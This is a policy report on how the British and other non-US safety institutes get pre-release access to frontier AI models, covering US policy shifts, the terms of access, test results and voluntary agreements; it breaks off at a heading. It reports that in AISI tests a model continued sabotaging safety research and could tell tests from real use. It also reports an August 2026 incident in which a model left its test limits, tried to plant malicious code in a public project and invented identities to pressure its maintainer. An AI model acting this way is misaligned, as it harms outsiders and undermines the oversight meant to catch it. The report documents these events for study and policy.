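# Access to frontier AI models for safety institutes outside the United States

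## Who tests frontier AI models, and how US policy has changed

Several governments run safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. They test, for instance, whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Most frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, are American. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have their headquarters in the United States, and Google DeepMind, based in London, has a Californian parent company. Many of the governments that want to test these models are outside the United States. A British or Japanese institute that wants to examine a new model before its release therefore needs the developer to agree and the US government, which has jurisdiction over the developer, not to block the testing.

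In 2026 the US government twice hindered foreign institutes' access to frontier models. An export-control order in June cut off access to two Anthropic models. In September it was reported that the government had asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's institute, a request it reversed in October. Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as British prime minister between June and September.

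### The testing bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) came first. It grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street, described in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak announced the institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The New York Times put its staff at roughly 100 in May 2026, with recruits from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. On its website, AISI reports more than 100 technical staff and offers recruits "priority access to top models".

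AISI has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not learn how developers train their leading models, but it has had more access than its peers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, according to The New York Times, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

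The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the Commerce Department. *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN article by Gold, reports that CAISI has roughly 30 people and less than $15 million a year in funding. The New York Times put CAISI's funding at about $10 million for 2026 and the British government's funding for AISI at £360 million, but it did not say what period the British figure covers, so the two cannot be compared as annual amounts. Several of Gold's industry sources found it ironic that a world leader in testing is British when most of the models are American.

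Two European Union bodies are also relevant. The EU AI Office, established within the European Commission in 2024, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. It is a regulator, unlike AISI, which is a research organisation. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was established in 2004 and is based in Athens. It has an interest in frontier models because the best of them can now find and exploit software flaws. Each body employs somewhat more than a hundred people, only some of whom work on frontier models.

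Japan launched an AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within a government agency for information technology. Singapore gave the same role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University a few months later, and South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 at a state-funded electronics research institute. All three are research and testing bodies. The New York Times also listed Australia, Canada, China, France and India among the countries with similar institutes.

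### How a model reaches the public

"Before release" sounds like a single moment, but a frontier model usually reaches the public in stages.

During internal use, which can last a long time, the model is run only by the developer's staff and any outside evaluators with the developer's permission. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased.

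The next stage is limited release, when the developer gives a chosen list of partners access to the model. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the standard example. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations rather than selling it generally, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. The government can also influence who is on the list. Gold reported that around the time of the June export-control order, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its most advanced model to government-approved partners. OpenAI objected that this approach was not sustainable, and later released the model widely.

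General release, the last stage, makes the model available to any customer. Fable, which Gold described as the public version of Mythos, reached that stage, while Mythos was at first available only to a list of partners.

A model in limited release is already in use outside the company. If an institute first receives the model at that stage, some chances to change or delay it have passed. A promise of access "before public release" is therefore weaker than a promise of access before anyone outside the company has the model, and this difference was central to US policy in 2026.

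### US policy from 2023 to 2026

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety on 30 October 2023, which led to the US AI Safety Institute. The administration planned to involve foreign governments from the start. In the order's statement of principles, the White House asked agencies to consider, where feasible, the views of "international allies and partners", among other groups. When the Commerce Department announced the institute's leadership, then commerce secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of "working in lockstep with our allies".

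In August 2024, NIST announced the institute's first agreements, which were memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI (*U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). A memorandum of understanding states an intention to cooperate and normally creates no legal duty. These two set out how the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. NIST said the institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on safety improvements. At that point the two institutes were working together, and a British tester could expect American officials to help.

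President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute that the order had led to survived, though its future was in doubt for some weeks. Most of its employees were still on probation and therefore easy to dismiss, and it expected cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort led by Elon Musk. Axios reported in *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) that the institute escaped because of support in Congress and the technology industry and the expertise of its staff. Musk's own AI company, xAI, had by then signed an agreement with the institute.

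On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into CAISI. Much of the testing work carried over. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and run unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, mainly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to study the AI systems of America's adversaries, including possible hidden backdoors.

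The mandate also directed CAISI to represent US interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Voluntary testing agreements between AISI and a developer don't conflict with this instruction, because they regulate nobody. But if a government tried to make such testing compulsory, the agency best qualified to advise it, CAISI, would be under instructions to resist excessive foreign rules. The mandate does not define "burdensome", so it is unclear how CAISI would treat a light testing requirement.

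According to the same statement, CAISI works regularly with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. Both CAISI, which tests American models, and the bureau answer to the Secretary of Commerce.

On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. Given what Axios had reported the year before, the xAI agreement was new in its terms at most. NIST also said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed to Axios, for *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, that this meant updated memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often give CAISI models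 with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. Evaluators from across the US government may take part, but NIST named no foreign partner this time.

Gold reported that CAISI deleted the announcement from its website within days at the request of the White House, which told the centre that the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump was about to sign.

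Trump called off a signing event for that order on 21 May because he disliked an earlier version of the text, and told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed it on 2 June without ceremony. PBS News observed that a longer review period might have looked too burdensome for such a competitive industry.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up two connected processes. In the first, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after classified tests of their hacking ability. In the second, developers may volunteer to give the federal government access to those models for up to 30 days. Under the order, the relevant section cannot be read to authorize compulsory licensing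 or preclearance. The order does not name CAISI, and it gives the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, only a consulting role in the design.

The 30-day period comes before a developer's planned release of a model to "other trusted partners", which is limited release in the terms used above, rather than before public release. A developer that followed the framework for a model like Mythos would involve the US government before the first Glasswing partner had the model. The 30 days is a maximum with no minimum, so a week would satisfy the wording.

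The order does not contain the words "foreign", "international" or "ally". The term "trusted partner" is undefined, so it is unclear whether AISI could count as one. Under the framework, developers and the federal government choose these partners together, and the stated aims are secure innovation and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as its example of trusted partners. A foreign testing institute fits that description poorly, though the wording does not exclude one.

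If AISI did count, a developer in the voluntary framework would have reason to give US officials the model first and seek their approval before sharing it with Britain. If it did not, the order would not change AISI's arrangements, since giving a model to an evaluator may not be a "release". The text allows both readings. A foreign government could not enforce either one, because the order creates no rights that anyone could assert against the United States.

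On 3 August, a White House official announced that the voluntary tests were final but did not explain what measures the government would use or how it would report results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without these details, allied governments that wanted to know how the framework affected them had to ask the developers or the White House.

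Asking CAISI had become less useful because in June officials told it to pause its public reports on the models it reviewed while the order took effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarised in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Gold's sources said the White House had also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and barred it from meetings with other agencies. Some officials wanted the NSA to handle testing instead. Others thought that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work. CAISI kept testing, but no federal agency or developer was legally required to act on its findings, as Transformer noted in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

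Its leadership also kept changing. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lasted four days as director in the spring. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

On 29 September, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By 12 October, news reports were calling CAISI by a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. That day, Reuters relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would answer to two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White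 House*, 2026). Trump had also just made the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, his "AI czar" to coordinate federal AI policy.

In early November CAISI still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Governments that could not test American models themselves could no longer count on reading CAISI's results.

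## What pre-deployment access gives an evaluator

Even when CAISI published its results, another government learned less from them than it would have by testing the models itself. To test a model before release, an evaluator needs pre-deployment access, which developers grant on widely varying terms. The value of that access depends on how early the evaluator receives the model, how long it has to test it, how deeply it can examine it, what it may publish and whether its findings can influence the release.

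### The terms of access

An evaluator that tests an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, has time to report problems before release, but the developer may then change the model. For example, Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that Anthropic announced in April 2026, at first failed to complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. A newer version later succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Waiting for the final version avoids this problem but leaves less time to act on the results.

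The length of the testing window also affects the findings. Before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, AISI's testers looked for jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities, tests and risks, reports that the testers got it to answer single questions about hacking within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack on its own, using software tools. An evaluator with only one day would have missed this more serious weakness.

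Computing power sets a similar limit. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports allowing up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, for each simulated network attack. The model's performance was still improving at that limit, so tests with too little time or computing power tend to understate what a model can do.

Access ranges from ordinary use to possession of the model itself. An ordinary user gets the model with its refusals and filters in place. With safeguards-off access, an evaluator can measure what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. An evaluator may also see the model's reasoning, which is the working text it produces before an answer. AISI had full access to this text in June. Anthropic also gave it a private interface showing the probabilities the model assigned to certain pieces of its output,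 which AISI used to make its test scenarios more realistic.

Internal documents help an evaluator decide where to look. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information. The researchers also worked with early safeguards and with data from classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's traffic for dangerous requests.

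The deepest access would include the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. An evaluator with a copy could run the model on its own computers, retrain it and study its internal workings. It would also have to protect the weights, which are extremely valuable to thieves. The private interface that Anthropic gave AISI in June does not include the weights.

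Whether an evaluator can publish its findings determines who else benefits from them. AISI published its April findings on its own website. Its June findings appeared in Anthropic's system card, as conclusions AISI had shared with the company, so readers of the card depend on Anthropic to present AISI's work fairly. The New York Times reported that AISI also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies.

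Influence over release is the weakest part of AISI's access. Anthropic says that outside testers' findings contribute to its risk assessments and launch decisions. But Anthropic decides whether to launch a model, and AISI has no legal power to delay the launch.

### What other kinds of access leave out

Anyone who buys access to a released model can test it, but the results may reflect its safeguards or a different model. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards. When these detect a hacking request, they block it or pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8.

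In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 produced a working attack on part of the Firefox browser in 88.4% of trials, against 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. A customer testing Fable 5 could learn a lot about its safeguards but would badly underestimate the hacking ability of the model behind them.

Cyber defenders can get much closer to the underlying model, as Anthropic's Glasswing partners did with Mythos 5. But a company protecting its own software has no reason to compare models or check whether they help with biological weapons. It also doesn't get access until the limited release.

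A public agency can be in a similar position. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had released the newer Mythos 5.1 to its partners. ENISA could study a very capable model but could no longer influence its release.

A summary of another government's tests offers even less, because the reader cannot choose the tests, rerun them or follow up a surprising result. A centre at Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, faced the same limit when it studied Anthropic's June system card. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to judge how transparent and verifiable the reporting was rather than to evaluate the models. In joint testing, by contrast,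 both governments work on the model. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their results in November and December 2024.

### What AISI's tests have found

AISI published its best-known evaluation, of Mythos Preview, in April 2026. The evaluation began with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

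Such exercises test skills one at a time, whereas a real attack links many steps across many machines. AISI had therefore built The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated takeover of a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

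The network was an easy target in some respects, because it had no active defenders and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but that its ability to attack well-defended ones remained uncertain.

These results came before any general release but after Anthropic had begun sharing the model with its Glasswing partners. AISI does not say when its testing began, and it claims no part in Anthropic's decision to keep the model from the public. The results mainly affected other organisations' defences. AISI used them to urge organisations to install security updates and control access to their systems, and security experts cited them widely.

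AISI began its June tests of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release. It examined early checkpoints for hacking ability, a pre-release checkpoint for signs of misbehaviour, and the final version of Fable 5's safeguards. Mythos 5 finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, which AISI judged level with Mythos Preview. AISI also tried a similar network with basic protections, such as anti-virus software on every machine. No model finished that one, though the best attempts reached step 21 of 23.

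The misbehaviour tests gave a more worrying result. AISI checked whether Mythos 5 would sabotage AI safety research when working as a research assistant, and it did not do so unprompted. But when AISI gave it records of work in which the sabotage had already started, Mythos 5 continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for each of two other Anthropic models.

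AISI was cautious about what this meant, since a model in ordinary use might never face such a situation. Mythos 5 was also better than earlier models at telling tests from real use, and good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can recognise the test. When AISI showed it a real record beside an artificial copy and asked which was which, it chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 72% for Mythos Preview.

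Anthropic released both models on 9 June while AISI was still testing Fable 5's safeguards. AISI described its results as interim findings from "a compressed testing window". Anthropic said it would keep working with AISI on the safeguards, so findings from the unfinished tests could improve only later versions.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to the public on 3 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The Cabinet Office, which supports the British prime minister, said that AISI had tested the model before its public release, The Next Web reported. On 28 September AISI published its finding that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra tried to tamper with other people's software without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

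AISI published its most striking results on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI built after Mythos Preview beat The Last Ones. It has stronger security, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity authority, on its new series of networks.

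AISI ran the test with the models' hacking safeguards disabled. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on 11, with an unrelated technical fault stopping its twelfth. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Zero Energy still lacked active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Even so, in eight months the best result rose from three successes in ten on a weak network to success in every completed run on a much stronger one.

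OpenAI had released both models by the time AISI published its report, so the report came too late to affect either launch. It did independently support OpenAI's rating of the models' hacking ability as "Critical". It also prompted a public warning from the NCSC, which told organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

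### Whether early testing makes models safer

None of these evaluations is known to have stopped or delayed a release, which supports the critics' case. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute "has no teeth" if it relies on developers to volunteer their models, The Next Web reported. He wants governments to make independent testing mandatory.

Voluntary testing could do harm by making a developer look more careful than it is. Anthropic's June system card contains several pages of findings from AISI, a respected government institute. A hurried reader might take them as approval, although AISI had not finished its work and does not approve models. A developer could gain this credibility by giving a few days of access.

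Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks safeguards, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the weaknesses his team reports and then get back to it. His team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the same process of finding and fixing weaknesses with Anthropic, OpenAI and CAISI, and credits the companies for sharing non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The British government says in its *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that this work helps companies make repairs before their systems are in wide use.

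A repair can also benefit later models. According to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks that internal and external testers, not just AISI, found in earlier rounds of testing.

Safeguards appear to be improving. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that the later one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. AISI still found weaknesses in every system it had tested. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement was due to AISI, because developers also do their own testing and hire private firms.

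A better measure of AISI's contribution is whether it finds problems that other testers miss. Anthropic's June release offers a rough comparison. The company ran a private competition that paid people to break Fable 5's safeguards, and 2,000 submissions produced no successful jailbreak. Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and got no harmful answers to single hacking questions, while AISI's testers got such answers within hours.

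The comparison is imperfect because contestants had to complete whole tasks and lacked the programming access needed to automate their attacks. A private company, Trajectory Labs, also got some answers to single questions when it spent about five days attacking very similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. AISI was therefore not the only outside group able to find this kind of weakness, but it quickly found one that two of Anthropic's other checks had missed.

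The case for early access is strongest for testing safeguards. Developers can often strengthen safeguards without retraining the model, and the public can't exploit weaknesses that are fixed before release. Dangerous abilities are harder to remove, so the main benefit of measuring them is that AISI can warn governments and companies, and earlier warnings are more useful. AISI's public warnings have so far come after at least some outsiders had access to the model, although it may have warned parts of government sooner.

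American testing alone might not provide the same protection. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, according to The Next Web.

### The August 2026 testing incident

In August 2026, AISI disclosed that models had acted against real people and organisations during one of its tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, models took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

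In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm.

AISI had switched off the filters against hacking and given the models internet access, as was common in such tests. Errors in some of the instructions also made the exercise look impossible to solve by the intended route. The instructions named several systems as off limits but did not specify how the models could use the internet, as OpenAI noted in its account.

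The incident is evidence that outside testing is valuable. AISI had never seen a model try to deceive real people in this way without being told to. Its tests before the June release had not revealed such behaviour, although they had shown that Mythos 5 was unusually likely to continue sabotage already under way. Some problems appear only after longer or different tests, so an evaluator needs to keep access after release.

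The incident also gives developers and the US government a reason to worry about sharing models with their safeguards off. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when a general security alarm detected unusual traffic. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour, but it had no system for monitoring the test live. It admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It has since promised live monitoring and tighter network controls, and on 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

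American developers have had similar failures. According to The Next Web, Anthropic published a review in September of four incidents in which its models reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed. Such failures are therefore a weak argument for keeping these tests inside the United States, though they are a reason to tighten security wherever the tests take place.

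## The voluntary agreements behind access

Developers voluntarily supplied everything AISI tested before release in 2026. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Since 2023, governments and companies have put some of this cooperation in writing, through summit statements, memoranda with individual developers and agreements between Britain and the United States. The published texts contain much less about early access than ministers' speeches did.

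### The Bletchley Park statement of 2023

In a speech at London Tech Week in 2023, months before AISI existed, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that the leading laboratories had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for safety research, the New Statesman reported.

The summit at Bletchley Park that November produced a document on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It is an unsigned chair's statement in which Britain, as host, recorded what the participants had accepted. Ten countries, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, took part, along with the European Union and the main American developers.

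The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations take place, before and after deployment, for models "developed within their countries", and would work with other governments "as appropriate". The companies accepted a responsibility to test their own models, but no company agrees in the statement to hand a model to a government. The statement has no clauses on confidentiality or withdrawal.

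Under this division of labour, a model built in California is mainly the US government's concern, and Britain takes part as a collaborator. The statement still gives countries where people only use the model two grounds for involvement. Their governments remain responsible for protecting citizens from serious risks. Governments also plan to share test results, but not access to the model, with countries where it will be deployed, if they can do so safely.

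Sunak described the outcome more generously. He announced that the companies and governments had committed to work together on testing new models "before they are released", according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

### Missed tests in 2024

Within three months, the companies and the British government were disagreeing about what the companies had agreed to. In February 2024 the Financial Times, as relayed by China Daily, quoted unnamed people close to the companies as saying that the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of AISI's tests. The same people urged the institute to work faster. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, replied on LinkedIn that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". A government spokesperson said that testing was already under way.

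That spring, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given AISI any of their models before deployment. Only Google DeepMind had done so, according to the Center for AI Safety's summary of the report. AISI did not get Anthropic's Claude 3 before deployment, though the summary called it the most powerful language model then available to the public. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

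The AI Security Institute's own account from the same period was more positive than Politico's but did not contradict it. The institute wrote of "real engagement" from the leading companies, but mentioned testing only one frontier model before deployment. Its larger exercise that April used models that were already public.

The companies fell short of the Bletchley agreement as Sunak and Hogarth had described it, but they did not breach the published statement, which contained no promise to share models. They may have said more in private, but nobody has published such a commitment.

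Access did improve. By November 2024, AISI had tested 16 models in its first year, including one from OpenAI (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). AISI had also been testing public models, so the total is not a count of pre-release tests. In the same months, however, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. Officials told Hersey that developers came forward because the institute was "world leading". The officials also wanted to work with more companies and expected promised legislation to make this easier.

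The improvement did not last for every developer. Google DeepMind, the one company that Politico had credited in 2024, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without first giving it to AISI. That summer, the company confirmed to Time magazine that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release. A group of British politicians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, signed an open letter asking Google to clarify its commitment to safety testing, but they had no legal remedy.

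### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the companies made their own commitments. Sixteen companies initially agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more had joined by February 2025. Their main commitment was to publish a safety framework setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model approached those risks.

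Under the voluntary commitments, companies agreed to assess risks before deploying a model and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". The possible evaluators listed in the text are independent third parties, the companies' "home governments" and other bodies those governments deem appropriate. A footnote defines a home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is the United States.

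AISI could therefore evaluate an OpenAI model as an independent third party, or as a body that the US government considers appropriate. The commitments give it no separate standing as the institute of a country where millions of people will use the model. Google DeepMind is a harder case, because it is headquartered in London but Google made the commitments.

The terms on openness also leave companies discretion. If information is too sensitive to publish, they should share it with "trusted actors", including their home governments, as appropriate. Companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company could comply by explaining that no government does.

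The commitments include no formal way to withdraw, but companies may change their approach as the science develops if they publish their reasons. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the commitments but regretted that they didn't cover companies' internal use of their models. Access would be most valuable to an outside evaluator at that stage.

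### Britain's memoranda with developers

The summit texts apply to many companies. Since 2025, Britain has also made separate arrangements with four developers. Three are memoranda of understanding with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AISI's parent department, and each covers far more than testing. The fourth, with Microsoft, is known only from announcements.

| Developer | Published | Terms on AISI | Duration |
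|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2025 | The two sides will "continue their research collaboration" on capabilities and security risks | None given |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | Cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information | None given |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | AISI receives "priority technical access" to frontier models | 36 months |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Research on ways to test dangerous capabilities and safeguards, according to the announcements | Not public |

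The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is about a page long. It continues an existing partnership between Anthropic and AISI but does not describe that partnership. The government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is even more tentative. OpenAI described its contents as "non-binding commitments to explore" various kinds of cooperation. Neither document mentions access to models before release.

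Only the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) mentions access to models, and it does not define "priority technical access". The phrase might mean access before release, better technical tools than ordinary customers receive, or access ahead of most customers once a model is released. The memorandum gives no date or stage of release for access, though this was an obvious thing to add after the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Isaac and Larter (2025) announced the memorandum in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, they emphasised joint research on safety and security.

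The other party to that memorandum is an American company, Google LLC of Mountain View, California, which agreed to provide Google DeepMind's models. Britain may therefore have no firmer hold on those models than on OpenAI's, even though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. If a developer stopped sharing its models, Britain could not sue under the memorandum. The documents contain no procedure for ending the cooperation early, and neither side needs one because the memoranda create no duty to continue it.

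The memoranda also lack confidentiality clauses, apart from terms on personal data in Google's. Confidentiality terms are probably in separate contracts, since a developer that gives AISI an unreleased model and details of its safeguards has a lot to lose from a leak. Each memorandum leaves binding agreements between the parties unaffected, and both Anthropic and OpenAI already had partnerships with AISI. The terms of those partnerships do not appear to be public, but they may include firmer promises about access or stricter limits on what AISI can publish.

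Microsoft and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced their agreement in May 2026 without releasing its text. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* covers new agreements with AISI and CAISI, including joint work to test the company's frontier models. The agreement with AISI involves research on testing methods and on how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes it the same way, more briefly. Neither announcement specifies when AISI will receive a model, whereas NIST stated that CAISI's agreements allow evaluation before public release.

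AISI's access has often been better than these documents suggest. Anthropic's memorandum contains no promise of early models, yet AISI received checkpoints of Mythos 5 before its release. Google's memorandum has the strongest wording of the three, but it came months after Google released a model without an early test. An institute can learn more about its likely access from a developer's recent behaviour than from the memoranda.

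### Agreements between Britain and the United States

On 1 April 2024 the two governments also signed a memorandum on cooperation between their institutes. The full text does not appear to be public, but the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the main points. According to the summary, the institutes intended to develop a common approach to evaluations, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test on a model already available to the public.

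The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* includes an intention to "share model access", which the official summary does not mention. If this meant that either institute could pass a model to the other, a developer's agreement with the US institute would also have benefited Britain. But according to the summary, the institutes share information only in accordance with national laws and contracts, so a developer could use its contract with one institute to keep information from the other.

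The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 later that year went beyond the minimum in the summary, because neither version was public when testing began. They show how much the institutes could do when the developer and both governments, including the Biden administration, were willing.

The next agreement was part of the broader Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology that the two governments signed during Trump's state visit to Britain in September 2025. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* contains one item on the two institutes. They were to work on measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models and exchange staff, but the item does not mention access to models.

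The deal created no legal obligations. Either government could end it with written notice, effective on an agreed date or after 180 days. It was to take effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal. The cooperation it planned between the institutes therefore depended on unrelated trade disputes.

In December 2025 the United States suspended the deal after seeking concessions in areas of trade outside it, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). British rules on food and industrial goods, among other barriers, had frustrated American officials. The British government responded that it wanted to resume talks promptly, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025). Google DeepMind had declared its support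 for the deal in its own memorandum with Britain less than a week earlier.

The 180-day notice period gave Britain no protection, because it applies to ending the deal, not suspending it. Talks restarted in February 2026, but disagreements over Britain's tax on digital services and its online safety rules remained unresolved. The revival was still only partial in late October, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026).

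The suspension did not stop AISI's testing. Anthropic gave the institute Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Mythos 5 before the June release, while the deal was still suspended. Developers evidently did not wait for the two governments to revive it. Britain lost a formal commitment, however weak, by the Trump administration to support cooperation between the institutes.

### Why developers agree

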